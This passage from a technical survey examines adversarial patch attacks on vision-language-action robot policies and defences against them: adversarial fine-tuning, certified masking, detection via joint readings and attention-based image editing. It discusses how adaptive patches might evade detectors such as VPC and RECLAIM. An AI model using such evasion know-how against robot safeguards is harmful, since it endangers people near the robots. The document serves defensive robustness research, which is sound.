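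The six comparisons are stronger evidence together than separately. Success fell in all six, which would happen with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, if EDPA-AF had no effect and each comparison were equally likely to go up or down. The average drop is (2.0 + 2.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 1.6 + 2.4) / 6 = 1.7 points. Its standard error is 0.9 points, calculated as the square root of the sum of the six squared standard errors, divided by six. The 95% range for the average loss is about −0.1 to 3.5 points, so a small loss on these two suites is likely and a large average loss is unlikely.

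Both calculations treat the six comparisons as independent, but the two π0 results come from a single hardened model. The OpenVLA rates after hardening, 77.2% and 51.0%, exactly match those Xu and colleagues published a year earlier, but the rates before hardening do not. Zhang and colleagues may have combined their own baseline with copied results. Without the OpenVLA rows, the average drop is 1.4 points, with a range from −0.4 to 3.1.

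The original OpenVLA experiments had more episodes, because Xu and colleagues averaged three runs of 500 for each rate:

| Suite | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9 | 82.1 | −3.8 |
| Object | 88.0 | 82.7 | −5.3 |
| Goal | 73.1 | 77.2 | +4.1 |
| Long | 51.9 | 51.0 | −0.9 |

Each rate comes from 1,500 episodes, so chance could move these differences by 2.5 to 3.6 points. The losses on Spatial and Object and the improvement on Goal are therefore probably real. Fine-tuning the encoder seems to shift clean success by several points in either direction, depending on the suite, and a margin based on episode counts does not capture this variation. A developer would need to repeat the hardening several times with different random seeds to learn how much it typically lowers clean success.

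Even a small drop can matter when success is high. OpenVLA-OFT's fall from 97.2% to 96.4% on Goal would raise the number of failures in 1,000 attempts from 28 to 36. Updates transferred from other tasks can lower success more, as they did for π0 on Long.

How much task success adversarial training loses on a real robot when nothing is attacking is unknown. In the PiPER trials, Zhang and colleagues report success without a patch only for the original policies, at 82% for pick-and-place, 70% for opening a drawer, 64% for stacking and 56% for a longer task, an average of 68.0%. The hardened policies averaged 48.5% with a patch in view. If removing the patch does no harm, they would succeed at least that often without it, so the loss is at most 19.5 points, which is too loose a limit to be useful.

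Running the same 100 trials per task on the hardened policies without a patch would have narrowed the range considerably, but chance could still have moved the average difference by about 6.5 points. Reliably detecting a 1.7-point loss would take roughly 12,000 trials per policy, so simulation will probably remain the main source of evidence on losses this small.

### Why the losses are smaller than on the earlier robots

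The type of attack probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a drawer handle has a brightness of 120 and the drawer behind it 130. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 8 can set both to 125 and make the handle disappear. A network that must withstand this attack can't rely on such faint edges, even in unaltered images. A patch leaves every edge outside it intact, so the encoder can learn to ignore the patch and still use fine detail elsewhere.

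The training objectives also differ. EDPA-AF and SARF both anchor the encoder to its original features, whereas the standard min–max objective uses only attacked images and has no anchor. The SARF ablation showed how much clean success depends on this anchor.

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) found a similar effect in networks that identify where a photograph was taken. After three passes through the training data, plain adversarial training had lowered the clean accuracy of two pretrained models by 9.5 and 6.9 points, compared with 2.2 and 1.4 points for the paper's anchored method, ARAFT. ARAFT reached 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack while losing less than 5 points of clean accuracy, a limit that no model from plain training met. Plain training eventually produced slightly more robust models, but they lost about three times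 as much clean accuracy as ARAFT's. Both methods started from the same pretrained models, so pretraining alone does not prevent the loss.

A larger network may also help. The driving networks had 0.4 to 7.7 million parameters, while OpenVLA's vision encoder has about 600 million. In the gesture results, the largest transformer scored 47.2% without AWP and 88.9% with it, which suggests that a large network still needs a suitable training method.

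Alternatively, LIBERO may be too easy to reveal the damage. An encoder that has lost some fine detail might still locate a bowl on a nearly empty table. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs several parts of a VLA policy's input and output, the CogACT policy had slightly lower clean success than AVA-VLA (94.0% against 95.0%) but higher success under disturbances (58.3% against 49.7%). Policies that perform almost equally on ordinary LIBERO tasks can therefore differ considerably in harder conditions.

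No experiment has separated these explanations. A direct test would be to adversarially train two copies of the same VLA encoder, one against patches and the other against small changes to every pixel, and compare task success without attacks on tasks that need precise vision.

### A theoretical limit on capability plus robustness

In *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, Tai (2026) argues that some trade-off is unavoidable for any VLA policy. The argument uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Entropy, H(A), is the total uncertainty about A.

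Let X be the clean observation, X̃ the attacked one and δ the attacker's change. Let A* be the expert's action, A the policy's action on the clean observation and Ã its action on the attacked one. Tai defines

capability = I(A*; A)

robustness = I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ)

and proves that

capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

The proof has three steps:

1. The policy's action cannot reveal more about the expert's action than there is to know, so capability is at most H(A*).
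2. Processing data cannot add information. The two actions come only from the two observations, so I(A; Ã) is at most I(X; X̃).
3. Mutual information is never negative, so subtracting I(A; δ) cannot raise the total.

The assumptions are mild. The attack must reach the policy only through the observation, any randomness in the policy must be independent of the attack, and the actions must take a finite number of values, which rounding ensures for continuous policies such as π0. The attacker may know the policy and adapt to it. The result also covers changes that are not simple additions, such as patches, but it does not cover attacks on the training data.

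The inequality is correct, but it does not support the claim that any architectural change must exchange capability for robustness within a fixed budget. The proof limits capability and robustness separately and then adds the two limits. If x is at most 3 and y is at most 5, then x + y is at most 8, but raising x to 3 does not force y down. Tai gives an example in which a policy reaches both maxima at once under random noise.

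The limit is also far too high to predict a practical loss. For OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, with a pixel budget of 8, Tai estimates a capability of 7.5 nats and a robustness of 1.4 nats. The limit is about 3,900 nats, because an image contains far more information than seven movement values. A tighter version uses the vision encoder's features instead of the images and lowers the limit to about 114 nats, which is still about 105 nats above the sum of the two estimates.

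OpenVLA's seven tokens can each take 256 values, so an action contains at most 7 × ln 256 = 38.8 nats, and robustness cannot exceed that. Tai's tighter version limits robustness to between 38.9 and 227 nats, depending on the suite and the attack budget. The simpler limit from counting possible actions is therefore stricter in all 16 combinations of suite and budget.

Tai reports 308 tests without a violation. A proven inequality can't be violated, so these tests mainly check the estimates. One comparison counts against the paper's argument. When Tai adversarially trained a small part of OpenVLA's language model, measured robustness fell from 1.4 to 0.2 nats and capability stayed at 7.54. All five policies in that comparison have the same capability figure, which suggests Tai reused the undefended policy's value instead of measuring each one.

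Even an accurate capability figure would not predict task success. OpenVLA had a capability of 6.9 nats on Object and 2.7 on Long, but in Tai's clean trials it completed three of six attempts on Object and five of six on Long. The paper's introduction puts the usual loss from adversarial fine-tuning at 5–15% of clean accuracy, but cites no source for that range, and the theorem does not imply it.

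### How often attacks have to happen

A developer can compare the loss with the gain if some estimate of the attack rate is available. Let q be the share of attempts that are under attack. Hardening loses some clean success in the other 1 − q and gains some attacked success in q. It raises the overall success rate when

q × gain > (1 − q) × loss

which means that the break-even attack rate is

q = loss / (loss + gain)

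For OpenVLA-OFT on Long, EDPA-AF lost 0.6 points of clean success and gained 33.8 points under patches optimised afresh against the hardened policy. The gain offsets the loss when 1.7% of attempts are attacked (0.6 / 34.4). In 1,000 attempts, 17 of them attacked, the hardened policy would gain about six successes under attack and lose about as many in the other attempts.

| Case | Clean loss | Gain under attack | Break-even attack rate |
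|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal, new EDPA patches | 0.8 | 63.2 | 1.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long, new EDPA patches | 0.6 | 33.8 | 1.7% |
| π0, Long, replayed EDPA patches | 2.4 | 39.8 | 5.7% |
| ResNet50 gesture network, budget 2 | 17.5 | 53.0 | 25% |
| OpenVLA, Long, AGSD patch | 2.8 | 1.0 | 74% |
| A loss ten times the gain | 10 | 1 | 91% |

If adversarial training really lowered clean success by ten times as much as it raised success under attack, it would improve overall success only for a robot that is attacked in more than 91% of its attempts. The AGSD row shows that a small clean loss is not enough to justify a defence. EDPA-AF loses only 2.8 points, but it helps so little against AGSD that attacks would have to be very frequent for it to be worthwhile.

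The low break-even rates are uncertain because the clean losses are uncertain. For OpenVLA-OFT on Long, the data are consistent with anything from a 2.6-point gain in clean success to a 3.8-point loss. With a 3.8-point loss, the break-even rate would be 10% instead of 1.7%. None of these studies estimates how often real robots encounter adversarial patches. Attackers may also choose which robots to target, so the attack rate could depend on whether the policy is hardened.

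The formula treats all failures as equally serious, but an arm that a patch steers into a person is worse than a bowl left on the table. If a failure under attack is ten times as serious as an ordinary failure, the gain counts tenfold, and the break-even rate for OpenVLA-OFT on Long falls from 1.7% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 338), or about 0.2%. If ordinary failures are ten times as serious instead, as they might be for a robot that handles glassware, the rate rises to 15%.

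## Effects on unseen scenes and camera views

The clean success rates in the previous section come from tasks, objects and camera positions the policies trained on. A policy can keep its score on these and still get worse on new ones. For example, if hardening made an encoder insensitive to green, the policy's score would not drop on a benchmark without green objects. Hardening might also improve performance in new scenes, which a test on familiar tasks would not show either.

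### Reasons to expect either result

A policy trained without adversarial changes to its images may find a bowl by a cue that happens to work in the training scenes, such as a faint edge between the bowl and one particular tabletop. Small pixel changes can erase that edge, so a policy trained against them has to rely on a more robust cue, such as the bowl's overall shape, which stays the same on another table.

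This helps less when the camera moves. *WARP-VLA* (2026) points out that a new viewpoint changes how positions in the image correspond to movements, as well as how things look. If the camera turns and the bowl appears further left, a policy can recognise the bowl and still reach too far left. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, 2023) trained image classifiers on adversarially chosen viewpoints. Finding the worst view is hard because a photograph shows an object from only one angle. An earlier attack, ViewFool, solved this by building a 3D model of each object from several photographs and searching over views of the model. For a robot, the 3D model would also have to include the moving arm.

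Training preserves only what its loss requires. Lechner and colleagues' adversarially trained driving networks did worse in autumn and at night, and FARE's training on ImageNet photographs damaged CLIP's features for satellite images. Watanabe and colleagues describe the clearest case in a VLA policy, where a robot trained on random hues chose between a red ball and a blue ball with roughly chance accuracy.

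Robustness to one kind of input also does not necessarily carry over to another. Guo and colleagues found that existing VLA policies built to withstand visual disturbances were no more robust to disturbed actions or instructions. Results described as "out-of-distribution" may not show that robustness carries over. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu and colleagues use the term for the camera attacks that their defence withstands, but they had trained the defence on the same six kinds of attack.

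### Hardening on one suite, testing on another

In their transfer experiments, Zhang and colleagues also measured how hardening affects unfamiliar tasks. They hardened encoders with EDPA-AF on LIBERO's Spatial suite, then added the resulting weight changes to policies for the Goal and Long suites. The table gives success rates (%) without any attack.

| Policy | Suite | Original | Hardened with this suite included | Hardened on Spatial only |
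|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Goal | 79.2 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 53.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 97.2 | 96.4 | 93.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 93.2 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| π0 | Goal | 93.8 | 92.2 | 87.6 |
| π0 | Long | 81.0 | 78.6 | 71.0 |

The average loss is 1.7 points when hardening included the suite and 6.6 points when it did not. With 500 attempts per rate, five of the six losses in the last column are larger than chance would explain. The loss therefore seems to be about four times as large on tasks that hardening did not cover, even though the robot, cameras and simulator stayed the same.

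Part of the damage to OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT may come from moving weight changes between separately trained policies. This is less likely to explain π0's losses of 6.2 and 10.0 points, because its source and target seem to have been the same policy.

Covering more scenes appears to reduce the harm to performance on unseen scenes. When Zhang and colleagues used SN-TRV to combine the updates from Spatial and Object, the average loss on Goal and Long fell to 2.2 points. EDPA-AF needs no demonstrated actions, so a developer could probably get a similar benefit by including images from many tasks in the hardening data.

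### View collapse

Policies with several cameras can also fail through "view collapse" under adversarial training, according to Zhang and colleagues, who cite *Does Adversarial Training Improve Generalization in Multi-View VLAs? Revealing and Mitigating View Collapse* by Waseda, Kurita and Echizen (September 2026). The term appears to mean that the policy comes to depend on one camera and neglects the others.

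A simple example shows how this could happen, though the mechanism in that study may be different. Suppose a policy estimates the bowl's position as a weighted average of one estimate from the scene camera and one from the wrist camera. Without an attack, both estimates are correct. An attacker can shift the scene camera's estimate by up to 2 cm and the wrist camera's by up to 3 cm. The worst error is 2.5 cm with equal weights and 2 cm with all the weight on the scene camera, so training against the worst case drops the wrist camera completely, and would do so even if the wrist camera's limit were 2.1 cm.

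| Disturbance in training | Weight on scene camera | Weight on wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, both cameras at once | 100% | 0% |
| Random errors, typically 2 and 3 cm | 69% | 31% |
| Worst case, one camera at a time | 60% | 40% |

All three policies are perfect on clean images, so a clean test doesn't show how they differ. If someone knocks the scene camera and throws its estimate off by 5 cm, the first policy misses by 5 cm and the third by 3 cm. In this example, attacking one camera at a time prevents the collapse but leaves the policy less robust to an attack on both.

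View collapse should be more likely when the training loss depends only on the final action and training changes the parts of the network that combine the camera views. EDPA-AF freezes those parts and keeps each image's features close to their original values, so it should be unlikely to make the policy neglect a camera.

The published attack results can't confirm this. On Long, a patch on the wrist camera hardly harmed OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA-AF, and patches on both cameras did little more harm than one on the scene camera. A policy that ignored its wrist camera would produce much the same pattern, but so would one that used both cameras and resisted patches in both.

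A policy can neglect a camera without any adversarial training. *MaskVLA* (2026) reports that VLA policies often become strongly biased towards the primary camera (usually the one that views the whole scene) and fail when that view changes or something blocks it. MaskVLA randomly hides the primary view during training, which forces the policy to learn from the wrist view, and provides all views when the robot is in use. *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking* (2026) extends this to two-armed robots by randomly hiding any of three cameras or the instruction.

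Masking only the primary camera would not help a policy that had come to rely on its wrist camera alone. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) includes a more balanced recipe that blacks out the scene camera in 10% of training samples and the wrist camera in another 10%, but never both. A developer could combine such masking with adversarial training, although these masking methods were designed for missing or changed views, not for optimised patches.

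### Repairing a policy for a new camera position

Failure from a new viewpoint does not always mean that the policy has lost the skill. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, adapted π0.5 to new camera positions with one human demonstration per task. Their smallest method, Feature Token Modulation (FTM), rescales and shifts the encoder's output:

new features = (1 + γ) × F + β

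Here F is the feature vector of one image region, and γ and β each have one number for every entry in F, 2,048 in all. Suppose one entry is 0.8 for the bowl and 0.4 for the table in the original view, but 0.5 and 0.3 in the new one. Setting γ to 1 and β to −0.2 for that entry restores both values.

A second method, Feature Linear Adaptation (FLA), adds small matrices to the vision encoder and trains them. The table compares both methods with one that adds such matrices throughout the policy.

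| Adaptation of π0.5 | Trained parameters | Success from new views (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5 |
| FTM | 4,096 | 87.1 |
| FLA | 4.7 million | 90.8 |
| Whole policy | 467 million | 90.3 |

FTM's result is striking because the method applies the same correction to every region of the image, so it can't move a feature from one place to another. The rest of the policy must still have been able to do the tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies mainly in the spatial features, which goes a little further than their evidence. Correcting the features could also compensate for a fault later in the network, and they did not train only the later parts for comparison.

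The repaired policy may also have learned to rely more on its wrist camera, whose view stays the same relative to the hand. A test with a camera masked would settle this, but the main results don't include one.

These policies had a demonstration to learn from, so their scores do not measure how well a policy copes with a view it has never seen. Li and colleagues also tested the OpenVLA-OFT policy that Fei and colleagues had trained on randomly varied scenes. It had scored 92.8% on the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus but averaged 65.2% on this new set of views, with 88.1% success for small changes in viewpoint and 42.1% for large ones. It did worse than ordinary OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite (67.1% against 90.0%) but far better on the Object suite (72.4% against 15.7%). Training on many views therefore does not guarantee success on others. In *The Moving Eye*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026)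 likewise argue that adding more fixed viewpoints is not enough, and propose also collecting data with a moving camera.

Tuning a policy for one kind of change can reduce its success on others. In *VLA-Retain* (2026), tuning the visual part of the X-VLA policy for new camera views raised its success on such views by 70.0 to 73.8 points over three training runs, but its average success on other kinds of change fell by 4.0 to 7.1 points. The overall score still rose because the gain was much larger than the losses. For example, a gain of 70 points on one kind of change and a loss of 4 points on each of six others raise the average by (70 − 6 × 4) / 7 = 6.6 points. The same tuning raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on other changes by 1.2 to 3.8 points, so the side effects depend on the policy.

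### Merging old and new weights

Another way to limit the damage from fine-tuning is to move the weights part of the way back. RETAIN, the method in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), averages the weights of the pretrained policy and the fine-tuned one:

merged weights = (1 − α) × pretrained + α × fine-tuned

Suppose the fine-tuned policy misses by 0 cm in the scene it trained on and by 4 cm in a new scene, while the pretrained policy misses by 4 cm in the first scene and 0 cm in the second. If the errors averaged along with the weights, a merged policy with α at 0.5 would miss by 2 cm in both scenes. If the gripper tolerates errors of up to 3 cm, the merged policy would succeed in both scenes, while each original policy would fail in one. Errors in a real network don't average this neatly, so merging has to be tested by experiment.

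In the RETAIN experiments, in simulation and on real robots, merged policies handled more variations of the new task and kept more of their general skills. Repeating the merge also let the policy learn several new skills in sequence.

RETAIN addresses fine-tuning on new tasks, not adversarial training. A developer could use the same formula to merge an encoder's weights from before and after hardening, but this might remove the protection before it brings any benefit. Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller version of SN-TRV's update and found that it gave much less protection without improving success on clean inputs. That update came from other policies, so a policy's own hardening might behave differently.

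### A test for hardened policies

To find out what hardening does outside the training conditions, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Start from one trained policy. Keep one copy unchanged, harden a second, and fine-tune a third for just as long on the same images without attacks. The third copy shows how much of any change comes from extra training alone.
2. Repeat both kinds of training with several random seeds. Wu and colleagues used three seeds in their comparison of training methods, with equal numbers of images and updates. They also kept the test patches and starting positions out of the training data.
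3. Test all copies on the familiar tasks, then with new camera views, new objects and new instructions, changing one thing at a time. The new instructions should cover at least two tasks in the same scene, so that a policy can't pass by ignoring them.
4. Report camera changes by size. In *Homeward* (2026), the success of three undefended policies fell by 42 to 72 points between the mildest and the strongest level, and a single average would hide this.
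5. Mask each camera in turn, on familiar tasks and with the other camera moved.
6. Repeat the tests under patches optimised against each copy.

The useful measure is how much more adversarial training lowers success in new conditions than in familiar ones. If success falls from 95% to 94% on familiar tasks and from 60% to 50% from new camera views, the extra loss is 9 percentage points. With 500 attempts for each of the four rates, chance could move that figure by about 7 points either way.

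For the masking test, a collapsed policy would stand out as in this invented example:

| Policy | Both cameras (%) | Scene camera masked (%) | Wrist camera masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 95 | 55 | 50 |
| Hardened, uses both views | 94 | 57 | 52 |
| Hardened, collapsed onto the scene camera | 94 | 4 | 93 |

High success with a camera masked means the policy doesn't need that view for the task. Low success is harder to interpret, because a black image is itself unfamiliar and may cause failures even in a policy that hardly uses the camera. The developer should also freeze each camera on its first image, as *Blackout vs. Freeze* does. A frozen image looks normal but stops matching the scene as the arm moves, so a policy that depends on that camera should start to make errors.

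## Defences that leave the policy's weights alone

A developer can also protect a policy while it runs by changing the images it receives or the activations inside its network. These defences require no retraining, but most add computation to every control step.

### Editing the image before the policy receives it

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduced BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"). Separate models first identify the parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task. BYOVLA disturbs each of these parts, measures how much the predicted action changes, and paints over or recolours the parts that affect the action. On a real robot, distracting objects and backgrounds lowered the success rate by up to 40%, and BYOVLA restored it to nearly normal.

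BYOVLA helped much less in tests by Guo and colleagues. Their figures imply that it raised π0's average success over the 17 disturbances by only 1.4 points. Five of the 17 disturb the robot's actions, which image editing can't correct. BYOVLA edits only image regions irrelevant to the task, so it would probably leave a patch on the target bowl in place.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use the policy's own attention instead of separate models:

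1. Average the vision encoder's attention over time, and discount it where the joint readings place the arm and gripper. The remaining peaks give up to five suspicious regions.
2. Try nine edits on each region, such as blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings, and run the policy on each edited image.
3. Keep an edit only if it reduces attention to the region and a different kind of edit leaves similar attention elsewhere.
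4. Choose the edit with the best combined score for reduced attention and a more certain action.
5. Reuse that edit for the next 20 control steps, as long as it passes some quick checks, then search again.

The table gives OpenVLA's average success (%) over the four LIBERO suites. The shuffled patch contains the UADA patch's pixels in random order.

| Condition | Undefended | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
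| No patch | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| Shuffled patch | 69.6 | 61.3 |
| UADA | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| EDPA | 3.3 | 53.8 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| UPA | 8.8 | 38.3 |

Without a patch, RECLAIM reduced average success only slightly, but success on the Long suite fell from 50% to 30%. Each of those rates comes from only 20 attempts, but RECLAIM also lost 25 percentage points on Long with the shuffled patch and 25 with a plain grey square, in 60 attempts each, so the loss on long tasks is probably real. On another policy, NORA, RECLAIM raised success under UADA only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

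RECLAIM roughly doubles the average time per control step, from 265 to 549 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Ordinary steps take 263 milliseconds, but each full search takes 5.9 seconds, so the average is misleading for a real robot. The robot would pause for about six seconds after every five seconds of operation. The simulation stops during each search, but in a real kitchen a person could move the bowl in that time.

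Zhu and colleagues do not report testing RECLAIM against an adaptive attack. RECLAIM examines only regions that receive high attention from the policy, so a tester should try a patch that disrupts the policy while receiving little attention.

### Comparing the image with the joint readings

A robot's joint sensors measure the position of its arm without a camera, so a patch can't change their readings. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* uses these readings to detect attacks such as VLA-Hijack, which disrupt how the policy locates its own arm. The method, VPC, first calculates which image regions should contain the wrist and gripper. It then compares each region's features with typical robot and background features from clean images, and gives region k a weight πₖ for how much it resembles the robot. The weights add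 up to 1. The mismatch is

D = √(Σₖ πₖdₖ²)

where dₖ is the distance from region k to the nearest region that should contain the robot. If 75% of the weight is on the real arm and 25% is on a patch eight regions away, D is √(0.25 × 64) = 4. Without the patch, it would be close to zero.

If D exceeds a threshold, VPC uses the gradient of D to find the pixels outside the arm that contribute most to D. It then blocks those regions from the vision encoder's attention, one at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the number of blocked regions reaches a limit.

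Setting the threshold requires only clean images and random-noise patches, not examples of an attack. VPC detected 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images.

The next table gives average success (%) over the four suites, with 100 attempts per suite.

| Policy | Attack | Without VPC | With VPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
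| OpenVLA | VLA-Hijack | 2.0 | 62.3 |
| OpenVLA | UADA | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| OpenVLA | EDPA | 0.3 | 62.0 |
| π0 | None | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| π0 | VLA-Hijack | 21.3 | 89.3 |

On Spatial alone, VPC raised OpenVLA's success under VLA-Hijack from 0% to 64%, and clean success was 79% with VPC and 78% without. A real WidowX arm running OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a UPA patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and VPC.

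VPC also did well against an attacker who knows how it works and adds D to UADA's objective as a penalty. As in the earlier test, which penalised disturbing the robot's features, a penalty large enough to avoid detection left the patch little more harmful than random noise. This test covered only OpenVLA on Spatial, and the attack was a form of UADA. The paper acknowledges that a patch that changes how the policy perceives the bowl but not the arm could escape detection.

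The method also depends on accurate camera calibration. When the camera turned by 5°, D was higher than normal in about 95% of random comparisons for both policies. This could warn the operator that someone has knocked the camera, but VPC would respond by blocking parts of an unattacked image.

The paper does not report how much delay VPC adds. The check should take little time, because the policy already computes the features the check needs. After an alarm, VPC averages the gradient over 16 noisy copies of the image and runs the encoder again for each region it blocks. On the earlier scale, one pass through OpenVLA's encoder takes 1 unit of computation and one pass through the whole policy takes 14. Blocking 20 regions would bring the total to about 67 units per step, nearly five times the normal amount, for as long as the patch stays in view.

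### Suppressing activations inside the network

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, let the patch into the network and then try to remove part of its effect. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the policy's activations as a combination of a few learned features. They then switched a UADA patch on and off during attempts and chose the feature that tracked it most closely. When a simple classifier detects a patch, the method changes each activation vector h to

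h − λzd

where z is the feature's strength, d is its direction and λ sets how much to remove. With z at 5 and λ at 0.2, the method subtracts d once, which is a fifth of the feature's contribution.

The benefit was small. On the Long suite, π0.5's success rose from 26.0% to 32.4% when the patch appeared ten times per attempt, for ten frames each time. With three appearances, it rose from 46.8% to 49.2%, which could be due to chance. When the patch stayed in view throughout, as a printed patch normally would, success fell from 12.4% to 9.0%. Without a patch, π0.5's success was unchanged, but SmolVLA's fell from 41.4% to 36.6%.

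Better detection would probably not help much. When the patch appeared ten times, success was only 29.2% even when the method was told exactly when the patch was visible. The method worked better against an unoptimised picture of a gripper, raising success from 4.4% to 33.6% with ten appearances, but Horiba and colleagues had trained the classifier on that picture. They do not report testing an adaptive attack or measuring the delay the method adds, though its extra calculations are tiny compared with the policy's own.

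### What CertVLA guarantees for one action

The results so far apply only to the attacks that researchers tried. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget. *CertVLA* provides one for patches by hiding parts of the image behind square masks. If the masks are M pixels wide and s pixels apart, at least one of them completely hides any patch with a side of up to

P = M − s + 1

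The developer chooses P, the width of the largest patch the masks are sure to cover, in advance. One set of experiments used a P of 38 pixels, which is smaller than the common attack patch of 50 by 50. With masks 75 pixels wide (M) spaced 38 pixels apart (s), an image of 224 by 224 needs 25 masks. Covering a 50 by 50 patch with masks of the same size would take 49. Success fell in the experiments as P grew.

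At each query, CertVLA does the following:

1. Apply one mask and compute the action A.
2. Keep that mask, add each of the masks in turn as a second one, and compute the action again each time.
3. If all these actions are close enough to A, execute A and certify it.
4. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask. If none passes, execute the action that came closest, without a certificate.

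One of the second masks must have hidden the whole patch, so one of the actions in step 2 is exactly what the policy would output for the same masked scene without a patch. The certified action is close to that action, regardless of what is printed on the patch or what the attacker knows.

This guarantee holds with certainty. Probability is involved only in setting the threshold for "close enough". CertVLA sets this threshold from clean episodes so that a new clean episode passes every check with probability at least 1 − α. The main experiments used α = 0.5, so up to half of clean episodes could fail a check without any attack. A smaller α would let more of them pass, but only by allowing larger differences between actions.

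With 25 masks, the checks run the policy at least 27 times and at most 651 times per query. At OpenVLA-OFT's normal speed, 27 runs one after another would take about two seconds to produce 0.4 seconds of movement. Running them in parallel would be faster, but the main results don't report the delay.

### Why a whole episode is harder

A certificate for one action doesn't cover the next, because the robot moves and the camera takes a new image. CertVLA certifies an episode only if every query passes. If each query had an independent 99% chance of passing, an episode of 50 queries would pass about 60% of the time.

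Even a certified episode can fail. The masks may hide the bowl, and then the action is wrong even without a patch. Small permitted errors can also add up, as constant action offsets did for π0. The proof guarantees success only if we also assume that the robot completes the task whenever its actions stay within the permitted differences.

The table gives success rates (%) under patch attacks, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

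| Policy | Successful | Successful and certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 |

A different patch could lower the certified rates by making more of the checks fail, although it couldn't push a certified action outside the permitted range. *CertVLA* fine-tuned OpenVLA, so OpenVLA's result doesn't show what the defence achieves with unchanged weights.

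On a real robot with a patch in view, CertVLA raised π0.5's success from 4 to 6 of 10 trials, and 3 of those 6 were certified. A difference of two trials could easily be due to chance.

### Randomized smoothing

Another kind of certificate comes from adding random noise to the input many times and taking the most common answer. If that answer has probability p under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, no change to the image shorter than

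R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ at 0.5 and p at 0.9, R is 0.64. Spread over a 224 by 224 image, this allows each value to change by less than half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. A 50 by 50 patch can produce a change of length 87, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

Estimating p normally takes 10,000 to 100,000 samples per image. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, found that 100 samples gave about half the certified radius that 10,000 samples gave. On four A100 graphics cards, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38, which is far too slow for a control step. Their theory covers robots that choose from a short list of commands, but they ran their experiments on LLaVA, not on a VLA policy.

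Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward of an episode instead of each action. The policy receives one noisy observation per step, so there is almost no delay. If it succeeds with probability p under noise alone, its success rate under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where B limits the combined length of all the attacker's changes during the episode. With p at 90% and B equal to σ, the guarantee is 61%, and with B twice as large it is 24%. Unlike CertVLA's episode certificate, this one allows some individual actions to change.

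The extra work comes before deployment. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per task to estimate the guarantee. They tested video games and simple control problems, and trained the policies with noise. For a 50 by 50 patch with σ at 0.5, B/σ could reach 174 in a single frame, which would reduce the guarantee to almost zero.

### Choosing between these defences and retraining

The next table compares defences of OpenVLA against UADA. The second column gives the success rate under attack as a share of the undefended policy's clean success rate. The papers used different patches and patch positions, so small differences between their results mean little.

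| Defence | Success kept under UADA | Change in clean success (points) | Added time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA-AF (retraining) | 29% | −1.5 | None |
| SARF (retraining) | 95% | −0.2 | None |
| RECLAIM | 77% | −1.3 | 284 ms on average |
| VPC | 94% | 0.0 | Not reported |

If the developer can train the vision encoder and the robot must react quickly, SARF is the better choice because it adds no delay. VPC achieved about the same result without training, so it makes sense to try it first when the camera is calibrated and the joint readings are trustworthy. VPC also suits unknown attacks better than activation suppression, whose classifier is trained on examples of a particular patch.

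VPC, RECLAIM and activation suppression need access to the network's internal values. A developer whose policy runs on someone else's server could use BYOVLA or CertVLA, which only need to submit images and observe the actions. CertVLA is the only one of these defences with a guarantee against patches, but it suits slow tasks where the robot can stop when a check fails. None of these image defences protects against reworded instructions.

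The papers on RECLAIM, VPC, activation suppression and CertVLA do not report combining their defences with adversarial training. VPC and EDPA-AF would be worth testing together, because patches that evaded VPC did little more harm than random noise, and EDPA-AF nearly restores OpenVLA's normal success rate when random patches are present. Developers would have to remeasure the typical robot and background features after hardening the encoder, then optimise new patches against both defences together.
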